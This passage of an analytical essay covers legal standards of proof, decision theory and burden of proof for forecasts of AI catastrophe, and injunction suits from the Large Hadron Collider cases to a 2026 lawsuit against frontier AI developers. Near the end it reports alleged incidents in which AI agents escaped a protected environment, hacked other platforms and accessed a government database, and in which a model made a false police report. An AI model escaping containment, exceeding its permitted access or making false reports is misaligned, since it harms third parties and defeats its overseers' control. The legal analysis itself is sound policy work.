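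Other recent studies have tested messages without probabilities. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found them much more worried about present harms than about future catastrophes. In tests with 1,063 people, the Centre for Future Generations found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising the public, behind themes such as jobs and children. These results cast some doubt on the idea that any mention of extinction will overwhelm a jury, although jurors in a long trial may react differently from people reading a headline.

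### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy for the prosecutor's fallacy is to use natural frequencies, which count cases from a single population, as the table of 1,000 models does. In *Communicating Statistical Information* (2000), Ulrich Hoffrage and colleagues gave criminal case files with DNA evidence to 27 German legal professionals and 127 advanced law students. When the files used probabilities, 13% of the professionals and about 1% of the students correctly worked out the probability that the defendant was the source. With natural frequencies, about two-thirds of the professionals and two-fifths of the students did. The share who would have convicted fell from about half to about a third.

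Thompson and Schumann's results suggest a limit to this remedy. Telling students how many people in the city would match reduced the share who committed the prosecutor's fallacy from 22% to 4%, but 17% of them ignored the match altogether, compared with 8% of the other group. The difference in how many ignored the match could have been due to chance. A safety report should therefore show both how a test result changes the probability and how many safe and dangerous models would get the same result.

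Budescu and colleagues found that printing the numerical range beside a verbal label, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the labels apart. The improvement held across countries and languages. Adding the range takes a developer little effort, but it does commit them to a more specific claim.

Instructions have worked less well. Kamin and Rachlinski warned some participants about hindsight and asked them to consider how else events might have turned out, but 56% found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who had no warning. Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for calculating punitive damages. Explaining why a company analyses risks worked somewhat better (the 76% in the table).

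A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, which *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* says American courts do only occasionally. None of the experiments above tested this, and neutrality alone would not prevent the errors they found. The expert could help more by restating both sides' figures in the same form, as the number of harms expected among a stated number of uses over the same period, for several base rates. Before relying on the result, the judge could explain it back to the expert and ask whether anything was wrong.

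## What standard of proof fits a claim about risk

An adjudicator who understands a probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. The ordinary civil standard is "more likely than not", which English lawyers call proof on the balance of probabilities. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some more serious findings, such as fraud or child neglect, and lawyers sometimes loosely put this at 75%. Judges generally avoid putting a number on the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, but scholars usually suggest between 90% and 99%.

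Kaplow (2012) says in *Burden of Proof* that lawyers have given surprisingly little thought to why the standards are set at these levels. Courts usually defend the civil standard by saying that a mistake in the claimant's favour is no worse than a mistake in the defendant's. MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy of law notes, *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, suggest why criminal cases differ. After an accident, somebody has to bear the loss, so a court that refuses compensation leaves it with the victim, whereas a court that acquits a defendant does not have to punish anybody else.

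These reasons do not apply well to forecasts of catastrophe. Under the civil standard, a regulator who had to prove that a model would cause a catastrophe could not stop a developer from releasing one with a 49% chance of doing so.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan proposed choosing the standard by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a regulator must either forbid an AI system or allow it, and that p is the probability that the system would cause a catastrophe. If the regulator forbids a system that would have been harmless, the public loses its benefits. Call that loss F. If the regulator allows a system that causes a catastrophe, the loss is A. Forbidding the system is the better choice when

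p × A > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + A).

If the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold for proof is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If wrongly allowing an AI system is 999 times worse than wrongly forbidding it, the regulator should forbid it whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%.

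Kaplow argues that this kind of comparison suits licences and other decisions about future conduct. Doctors already reason this way. They may recommend a cheap vitamin to patients who will probably not benefit, but they want to be almost certain of a diagnosis before starting a dangerous cancer treatment. An examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before letting them carry hazardous substances than before letting them drive a car. By the same reasoning, a model that could help design a pathogen should face a much stricter test than one that recommends films.

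Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, uses the same arithmetic but argues that no criminal court should convict somebody who is probably innocent. Both kinds of wrong verdict fail to do justice, but a wrongful conviction also imposes a punishment that the defendant does not deserve. It is therefore always the worse mistake, so the threshold for conviction is always above 50%. This argument depends on punishment, so a regulator could still refuse a licence at a much lower probability.

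Kaplan's formula leaves out the value of correct decisions. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, explains that Tribe corrected it to cover all four outcomes. Each loss is then the difference in value between the wrong decision and the right one in the same circumstances. Suppose a wrongful conviction scores −10, a wrongful acquittal −1, a rightful conviction +1 and a rightful acquittal 0. Convicting an innocent person scores 10 points lower than acquitting them, and acquitting a guilty person scores 2 points lower than convicting them. The threshold for conviction is therefore 10/12, or 83%, even though a wrongful conviction is rated ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

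This correction matters for AI because forbidding one dangerous system may not prevent the harm. Suppose a rival would probably release a similar system anyway, so that forbidding the system prevents only half the expected harm. The loss from wrongly allowing it is then half as large, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

People also disagree enormously about the losses. Jellema describes a survey about restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary, while the median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. In Kaplan's formula, the patients' answer gives a threshold of 99.3% and the psychiatrists' gives 12.5%. Developers and the people exposed to their products could differ just as much. An expert who testifies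 that a risk is "high enough to act on" is therefore making a value judgement as well as a forecast. A legislature has a better claim than the expert to make that value judgement.

The inputs are also easy to adjust. Jellema calculated a threshold for detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent further crimes. Jellema first assumed that failing to detain a dangerous person was ten times worse than detaining a harmless one, which gave a threshold of about 10%. Jellema thought this was far too low, reconsidered the losses and arrived at about 50%. Revising assumptions that lead to an unacceptable result can be reasonable, but a developer or a campaigner could do the same to reach any threshold they wanted. A regulator should therefore set the values of the losses before seeing the risk estimate for a particular system.

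### When the possible harm is immense

If wrongly allowing a system is a billion times worse than wrongly forbidding it, the probability of harm that justifies forbidding it falls to about one in a billion. Someone could then argue that human extinction would be so bad that even the slightest chance of it justifies stopping any technology. No developer could show that the probability was low enough to meet that standard.

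One reply is that stopping a technology can also lead to disaster. Kaplow points out that high stakes can increase the harm from both wrongly allowing and wrongly forbidding something, and that multiplying both losses by the same number leaves the threshold of proof unchanged. Forbidding an AI system might prevent it from helping to stop a pandemic, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose that allowing a system carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction and forbidding it carries a 0.8 in 1,000,000 chance. Forbidding it would then reduce the probability of extinction by only 1 in 5,000,000.

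If the harm is large enough, even a one in five million chance of it could outweigh the system's ordinary benefits, so this reply does not defeat the argument on its own. The reply matters mainly because nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to know whether building the system or not building it is riskier. A slight change in either estimate would turn an argument for stopping the system into an argument for building it. This problem is much smaller when tests and known failures suggest a risk of 1 in 100, because a claim that not building the system is equally risky would need evidence too.

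Another reply is to require a minimum of evidence before counting a danger. Objectors would have to establish facts that make the catastrophe a real possibility, such as that a model can carry out a particular attack and that its safeguards would not stop it. A developer could then benefit from not looking for dangers, so a regulator should apply this rule only after the developer has carried out a reasonable search.

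### How large a risk, and how sure

American asylum law sets a low threshold of probability but still requires a minimum of evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) concerned a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his political activities. She feared the same treatment if the United States sent her home. An immigration judge rejected her claim because she had not shown a "clear probability" of persecution, meaning that persecution was more likely than not.

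The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge had used the wrong standard for asylum, which requires only a "well-founded fear" of persecution. It quoted a scholar's example of a country that kills every tenth man or sends him to a labour camp. Anyone who escaped would have a well-founded fear of going back. An official could not reject a claim just because the applicant had only a 10% chance of being shot or tortured.

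The Court endorsed a reading under which persecution need only be a "reasonable possibility", provided that the evidence establishes an objective situation. Applicants could not rely on fear alone. They would have to prove what was happening in the country, but not that persecution would probably follow.

The Court decided *Cardoza-Fonseca* by interpreting the words Congress had chosen, so the case sets no standard for AI, but the structure of the law is a useful model. Applicants who meet the lower standard become eligible for asylum, though the government may still refuse them. Those who show that persecution is more likely than not have a right not to be returned to the country where they would face it. An AI regulator could similarly accept a low probability of catastrophe as grounds for further tests or a temporary restriction, and require a higher probability for a permanent ban.

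A rule about risk needs to specify both how large a risk is tolerable and how sure the adjudicator must be that the actual risk is within that limit. Kaplan's formula, applied to the catastrophe itself, helps set the limit, which might be 1 in 10,000 a year. The required certainty is a separate choice. Jellema notes that several legal systems separate the two for preventive sanctions, with one standard for the probability of a future crime and another for confidence in that probability.

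Confusing the acceptable level of risk with the required level of confidence can have absurd results. Suppose a law required developers to prove "with 95% certainty" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. This could mean that a 5% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, or that the developer must make the regulator 95% sure that the risk is below some much smaller, unstated limit.

### The most likely value, the average and the upper bound

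Stating both levels does not settle every case. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. After hearing the evidence, an adjudicator is 90% sure that a model's yearly risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The developer has proved on the balance of probabilities that the risk is below the limit. It would even meet a 75% standard. But the expected risk, which is the average of the two possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is

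0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit. If a regulator approved 1,000 models on evidence like this, it should expect about one catastrophe a year. If every model were exactly at the limit, it should expect one every ten years.

The adjudicator could instead use an upper bound, such as the lowest value they are at least 95% sure the risk does not exceed. The table compares the three rules for this adjudicator and for two others with slightly different beliefs.

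| The adjudicator's beliefs about the yearly risk | Most likely value | Average | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 1 in 1,000,000 and 10% for 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000: allow | 1 in 1,000: refuse | 1 in 100: refuse |
| 96% for 1 in 1,000,000 and 4% for 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000: allow | 1 in 2,500: refuse | 1 in 1,000,000: allow |
| 94% for 1 in 1,000,000 and 6% for 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000: allow | 1 in 16,000: allow | 1 in 1,000: refuse |

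The most likely value is a poor guide to rare disasters. It would stay at one in a million even if the less likely possibility were certain catastrophe. An upper bound ignores how high the risk could be above it, which is why the second model passes. The result can also depend too much on the percentage chosen. For the first adjudicator, going from a 90% to a 91% upper bound raises the figure from one in a million to 1 in 100.

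For a decision that cannot wait, the average is usually the best of the three, because the expected number of catastrophes depends on it. Kaplow treats unknown harms similarly, using the average harm for cases that a tribunal cannot tell apart. But the average can depend almost entirely on the figures with the least evidence behind them. If the first adjudicator's worse possibility were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the average would fall to about 1 in 10,000, almost exactly the limit.

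An average also doesn't show how much a further test could help. Suppose the first model always passes a new test if its risk is 1 in a million, but passes only 5% of the time if its risk is 1 in 100. After a pass, the probability of the higher risk falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the average risk falls to about 1 in 18,000. The regulator could then approve the model. If the adjudicator had instead been certain that the risk was 1 in 1,000, the average would have started at the same value, but no such test could have lowered it. A regulator should therefore decide by the average but ask for the whole range of possibilities, to judge when to postpone the decision and order more tests.

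The average can also show how sure an adjudicator needs to be. If a developer says the risk is one in a million, but it would be 1 in 100 if the developer were wrong, the adjudicator must be just over 99% sure that the developer is right for the average to stay below 1 in 10,000. If the risk would instead be 1 in 1,000, about 90% is enough. This is the flawed-argument formula of Ord and colleagues used in reverse. The certainty needed depends on how bad a mistake would be, so no single level suits every safety case.

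### Who should bear the burden

On the balance of probabilities, the burden of proof decides a case only when the adjudicator is exactly undecided. It matters far more under a stricter standard. If the standard is 95% confidence, a developer who bears the burden loses unless the adjudicator is at least 95% sure that the risk is below the limit. If objectors bear the burden instead, they lose unless the adjudicator is at most 5% sure of that. Whoever bears the burden therefore loses whenever the adjudicator's confidence is between 5% and 95%. The adjudicator who was 90% sure would refuse the model if the developer bore the burden and allow it if the objectors did.

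Existing law places the burden of proof differently in different fields. Kaplow notes that people usually need permission before they may drive, whereas the state must justify confining someone to a psychiatric hospital. In the Benzene case, American regulators had the burden of showing that a workplace chemical posed a significant risk.

A major reason to put the burden on AI developers is that they have most of the information. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies reveal so little about their testing and decisions that checking their safety is largely left to them and to evaluators they hire. An objector may not know that a worrying test result exists, let alone be able to repeat the test. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the companies also have most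 of the expertise and that governments will find it difficult to catch up.

Making developers disclose their evidence would solve part of this problem without shifting the burden of proof. A proposed European Union directive would have let courts order such disclosure and presume some of the causal links that claimants struggle to prove. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Disclosure would help less if only the developer's staff could interpret the documents.

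Wrongly allowing a catastrophe is worse than wrongly delaying a product, which is another argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. But an adjudicator should not count the harm of a catastrophe twice. If the legislature has already set a very low limit because catastrophes are so harmful, that harm is not a separate reason to demand near certainty that the risk is below the limit. Comparing the average risk with the limit avoids double counting, because the average already includes the chance that the developer is wrong.

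Those who would put the burden of proof on objectors argue that people should be free to act unless someone can show that their actions create a danger. They add that nobody can prove safety, because a developer can refute a specific allegation but not every danger a critic might imagine. Littlewood and Strigini showed how quickly the testing needed to support a very low failure rate becomes impractical.

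A developer only has to show that the risk of a catastrophe is below the limit, not that a catastrophe is impossible. For the most capable models, there may not yet be enough evidence to prove even that. Putting the burden on developers would then amount to a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban should say so instead of inviting safety cases that cannot succeed. But the same lack of evidence would prevent objectors from proving that the risk was too high, so putting the burden on them would allow every such model until one caused a disaster.

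Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence on a point from the burden of persuading the adjudicator about it, and a regulator could divide these between objectors and the developer. Objectors would have to produce evidence of a specific reason to doubt the safety case, such as a way around the model's safeguards. The developer would then have to persuade the regulator that the overall risk was still below the limit. This seems fairer than making either side do everything. For dangers that only the developer could have discovered, though, the developer should have to produce the evidence as well.

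The choice also affects what developers do before they apply. Kaplow points out that the prospect of refusal influences decisions such as whether to research a new drug. A developer that expects to bear the burden of proof has a reason to gather safety evidence throughout training, but it may also abandon useful projects whose safety would be very expensive to show.

### The Hand formula

In a lawsuit after an accident, the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant was negligent, meaning that they took less care than a reasonable person would have. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to take a precaution depended on three things: the burden of taking it (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss if the accident happened (L). Failing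 to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so courts should compare B with the expected loss the precaution would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a $20 million safeguard would halve its probability over the coming year. If the probability without the safeguard is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50 million and the developer should pay for it. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss prevented is only $5 million, and the developer is not negligent for leaving the safeguard out.

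The claimant has to prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, but can do so without proving that the risk was probably high. In the earlier example, the evidence supported a 90% probability that the risk was 1 in a million and a 10% probability that it was 1 in 100. A juror who mistakenly used only the more likely figure would value the safeguard at $50,000 and find for the developer. The probability-weighted average risk is 1 in 1,000, which makes the safeguard worth $50 million. If a reasonable developer would have had the same evidence before the accident, the claimant should win, even though the risk was probably tiny.

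A developer can be liable even if its competitors take no more care than it does. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats did not. A radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost because the tugboat didn't have one.

Courts mostly weigh costs and benefits without calculating them precisely, according to *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law*. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found two eye doctors negligent for failing to give a young patient a simple, cheap glaucoma test, although only about one in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease and doctors did not routinely test that age group. In an AI case, a risk estimate would therefore probably inform a jury's view of what was reasonable without determining the verdict.

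Weil would go further and hold developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous AI, so that a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. The risk estimate would affect the damages instead. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and no company could pay for a million deaths. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages to lawsuits over smaller accidents, to make developers pay for the larger disasters they risked. The party with better information would also have to prove part of the case. Weil says insurance policies currently tend to cover at most around $10 billion, and would treat larger losses as uninsurable unless the developer proved it could get more cover.

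One of Weil's examples is a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction and a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. With a world population of eight billion, those risks amount to 8,000 and 100 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, a figure that American regulators use, the total is $81 billion. Weil would spread this sum across the smaller accidents that such a system might cause. Almost 99% of the total comes from the extinction estimate, so if the developer's expert persuaded the jury that the chance of extinction was one in 100 million, the total would fall to $1.8 billion.

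Weil expects opposing experts to argue about such figures and does not think juries need to be accurate, as long as they do not consistently err in one direction. Hindsight bias, however, would tend to push awards upwards. Current law is also an obstacle, because American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that caused an accident through ordinary carelessness, or through no fault at all, would therefore not have to pay them.

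## Asking a court to stop AI development because of a forecast

Courts award damages only after an accident, which would be too late if the accident were human extinction. People who take forecasts of catastrophe seriously therefore have a reason to sue earlier and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Courts can issue injunctions to prevent future harm, but they are reluctant to when the main evidence is a prediction.

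### What a court requires before the harm happens

Anyone who sues in an American federal court must first show standing, which means they have suffered or will imminently suffer an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably relieve. A small risk to each person can be enough if many people face it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that let companies keep using a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Each person's lifetime chance of getting skin cancer as a result was about 1 in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably get it. The appeals court found that the group had standing but ruled against it on the merits.

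That reasoning does not help with extinction. Adding members makes it more likely that at least one of them will get skin cancer, but it does not change the chance of extinction, which would kill all of them or none.

A trial may be years away, so plaintiffs often ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether the US Navy's sonar training off California would harm whales and other marine mammals. A plaintiff must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of such harm. The Supreme Court said this was too lenient,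 and added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm.

Read literally, the *Winter* test rules out relief based on most forecasts of catastrophe. If a plaintiff proved a 10% chance that a model would kill a million people before trial, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, but the plaintiff would not have shown that anyone was likely to die. The plaintiff could reply that exposure to such a risk is itself an injury. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win, and that she did not think the majority had ended that practice.

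California's courts consider both how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), about a school district that planned to close six weeks early for lack of money, the state's supreme court explained that the stronger the showing on one question, the less the plaintiff needs on the other, though there must be some possibility of winning. A California judge who gave the plaintiffs a 30% chance could grant the order if denying it would harm them far more than granting it would harm the defendant, which is similar to the result under the cost-of-error threshold in the previous section. Under *Winter*, a 30% chance would usually not be enough.

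Both tests concern harm before the case ends. If the trial is two years away, the judge needs the probability that irreparable harm, or a step nobody could later reverse, will occur in those two years. An estimate for the whole century will usually be far too high for this purpose.

### The collider that might have swallowed the Earth

The closest precedent is a set of lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that started up in 2008. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered mainly that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years. A 2008 safety report by five physicists estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes on Earth.

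Critics pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Many of these stars are very old, which suggests that dangerous black holes do not form.

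In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the collider pending a further safety review. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, they relied on a law that requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the United States' part in the project was not a major federal action. The country had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and did not control the project.

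An appeals court agreed with the result in 2010, but on the ground that Wagner lacked standing. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and the court held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if it were, the American government had not caused the danger and could not remove it, because the European laboratory CERN built and ran the collider.

No judge in *Sancho* decided whether the collider was safe. The ruling on speculative fear would help an AI developer in federal court, but the rest of the decision would not, because a company controls the model it trains and an order against the company could stop the training.

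Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to addressing the substance of the claim. A German woman living in Switzerland argued that the state's duty to protect her life required her government to use its position at CERN to prevent the experiments. In February 2010 the court refused to take up her complaint. It held that the size of the feared harm, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments might cause it. She had to offer at least a conceivable connection, and general distrust of physics was not enough. The court reasoned that otherwise anyone could block any research by inventing a disaster it might cause.

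Under the German rule, the person bringing the case must explain how the harm would happen, but does not have to show a minimum probability. This is a sensible way to deal with the problem of immense harms, because courts can dismiss invented dangers without anyone having to estimate a probability of one in a billion. The rule's weakness is that some real dangers are hard to explain in advance. Before the Castle Bravo test, a critic who said that the designers might have left something out would have been right but, like the designers, could not have described the missing reaction.

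### Examining the people who made the safety argument

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, suggests how judges who cannot follow the physics could assess a safety argument without simply trusting the experts or stopping the experiment whenever somebody objects. They could examine how settled the theory is, whether the work contains mistakes, and whether the people who made the argument had reasons to neglect the danger, such as loyalty to colleagues, shared assumptions or a stake in the project. Courts already assess witnesses this way when they cannot check the facts themselves.

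Such a judge would find plenty to examine in the collider's safety argument. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, and it was hard to find an expert who had no professional interest in the results. The argument had also changed. In 1999, physicists assessing an earlier American collider said it had far too little energy to make black holes. Theorists then proposed that the Large Hadron Collider might make them if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the prediction that such black holes would evaporate at once, though nobody had observed a black hole evaporating. Physicists added the evidence from dense stars in 2008.

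Johnson saw this history as a warning, since physicists had expressed great confidence in each argument before replacing it. But careful people can also replace an argument because critics have found a gap in it. The last version relied on stars that astronomers outside CERN could observe, and a committee of outside scientists endorsed it. To decide whether it was stronger than the earlier versions, the judge would have to return to evaluating the physics.

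How much Johnson's method can reveal depends on what the judge finds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that interested people write 95% of sound safety arguments and 99% of flawed ones. Discovering that the authors had a stake then changes almost nothing, because nearly all authors have one. Suppose instead that developers have hidden a serious internal objection in 5% of the cases where the argument is sound and 30% of the cases where it is flawed. Finding such an objection would raise the probability that the argument is flawed from 5% to

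(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 24%.

A court should therefore spend little time on who paid the authors and much more on what they left out. Parties to an American lawsuit can demand emails, abandoned drafts and the names of staff who disagreed. That makes the method more promising for examining AI developers, whose safety cases rely heavily on judgement and private test results, than for examining physicists who publish their calculations.

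The method doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. Even if there is a 24% chance that a safety argument is flawed, the judge still needs some idea of the danger if the argument fails, and a careless laboratory may be doing something harmless. Johnson's scrutiny works best after the plaintiffs have met a requirement like the German one, and the judge should apply the same scrutiny to the plaintiffs' experts.

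### The suit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofits have asked a court to stop the most advanced AI development. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their suit in San Francisco's state court names Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX AI companies.

It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, including ones that a company only proposes to engage in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

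- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms health or interferes with property across a whole community.

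EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits seek an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Standing may be easier for these plaintiffs than it was for Wagner. California's state courts do not apply the federal rules, but a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it was not simply preparing to sue. According to ABC News'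 *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to respond to the threat from the companies' models. If they can prove this, their standing will rest on resources they have already spent, and the court will not need to estimate the probability of extinction to decide it.

### Executives' forecasts and recorded incidents

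The probability matters when the judge considers whether to issue the order. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes several leaders of the companies, but only Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a percentage. He said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly".

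The 25% figure should avoid the hearsay objection in the case against Anthropic because it is a party's own statement, though it would not automatically do so in the case against Google. California judges decide unfair competition claims without a jury, so the risk of prejudice is also lower than in *Musk v. Altman*. Some of the other quotations are weaker evidence. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he wrote this months before OpenAI was founded, so the company can deny that he was speaking for it.

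The larger difficulty is that the 25% does not measure how much the order would reduce the danger, which is what a judge needs to know. The estimate covers the whole technology, including models by developers outside this lawsuit, and Amodei gave no period and did not define "really, really badly". Suppose the chance of an irreversible catastrophe before the trial is 1% without the order and 0.8% with it, because other developers carry on. The order would then reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points, less than a hundredth of Amodei's figure. Removing a 1-in-500 chance of a global catastrophe could still be worth a great deal, but the plaintiffs need evidence for that reduction, and an interview about the future of AI does not provide it.

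One of the plaintiffs' best quotations contains no probability. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. This is good evidence that the harm would be irreparable, because a company that could not pay for the damage can hardly argue that the victims should wait and sue for compensation. It does not show that a catastrophe is likely, because companies have a legal incentive to warn investors about every conceivable risk.

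The plaintiffs cite recorded incidents as well as forecasts. They say that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also describe unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, and a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police.

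These incidents provide some of the evidence that Sancho and Wagner lacked. They are past events with known causes, and they show that safeguards have failed and suggest how a worse failure might begin. If the facts hold up, a judge could conclude without a forecast that some agents will probably break into other people's systems again. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Getting from a hacked database to a global catastrophe would also take a much more capable system, a reason for it to do lasting harm, and a failure by everybody to stop it. Evidence that the first safeguard failed raises the probability of the whole sequence, but does not establish the later steps.

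Orders against the five practices therefore need different evidence. The incidents could support an order against running agents without reliable containment and monitoring, but an order against developing superintelligence would have to rest on a forecast.

### What the companies are likely to argue

As of 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that some lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

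The companies will probably argue first that a nuisance must already exist. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeals court rejected a claim by property owners who feared that fuel tanks at a nearby airport might explode, partly because fear of a future accident is not enough for a private nuisance. The plaintiffs can answer that the hacking has already harmed people. That answer is strong against the companies whose models were involved but weak against the others.

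The companies' second likely argument is that elected officials should decide. California judges can decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to make complex economic policy. The companies can point to the state's law on frontier AI, which regulates development without banning more capable models, and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, includes a request for outside safety checks but, as EconoTimes notes, no sanctions. The plaintiffs can reply that, under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), another law protects a business practice from an unfair competition claim only if it clearly permits that practice. Still, a single trial judge may hesitate to set national AI policy after hearing only the evidence these parties choose to present.

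The wording of the order is another weakness. A court must tell defendants clearly what they may not do, because it can punish them for disobeying. The order would have to define "more capable", since a new model may be better at programming and worse at medical advice. It is also unclear how the companies could make a model safer without improving it in other ways.

The companies will also say that stopping them would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Courts should scrutinize this argument as closely as a forecast of catastrophe, and a developer that uses it should have to show which rivals would catch up, how soon, and why their models would be more dangerous. On the other side, companies that slow down under a court order have a much better answer to the charge of illegally agreeing to do so than companies that agree among themselves. Bot Mutiny mentions a CBS News report of a separate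 lawsuit that makes this charge against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children. In September he asked a state court in Highlands County to halt the company's development of new models, as WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports. He argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The halt would apply to development without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models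 unless the company can ensure that the models share human values.

Florida's condition is easier to satisfy than the eight states'. OpenAI could hire outside overseers within months, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's values, so the eight states' condition might amount to a ban. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and it may now argue that no order is needed. Courts are usually wary of that argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over.

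A court seems unlikely to order a complete freeze on this evidence, at least before a trial. A narrower order on containment, monitoring or outside oversight is easier to defend. It would address harm that has already happened, burden the public less if the forecasts are wrong, and still reduce the risk if they are right.

### The protester's defence

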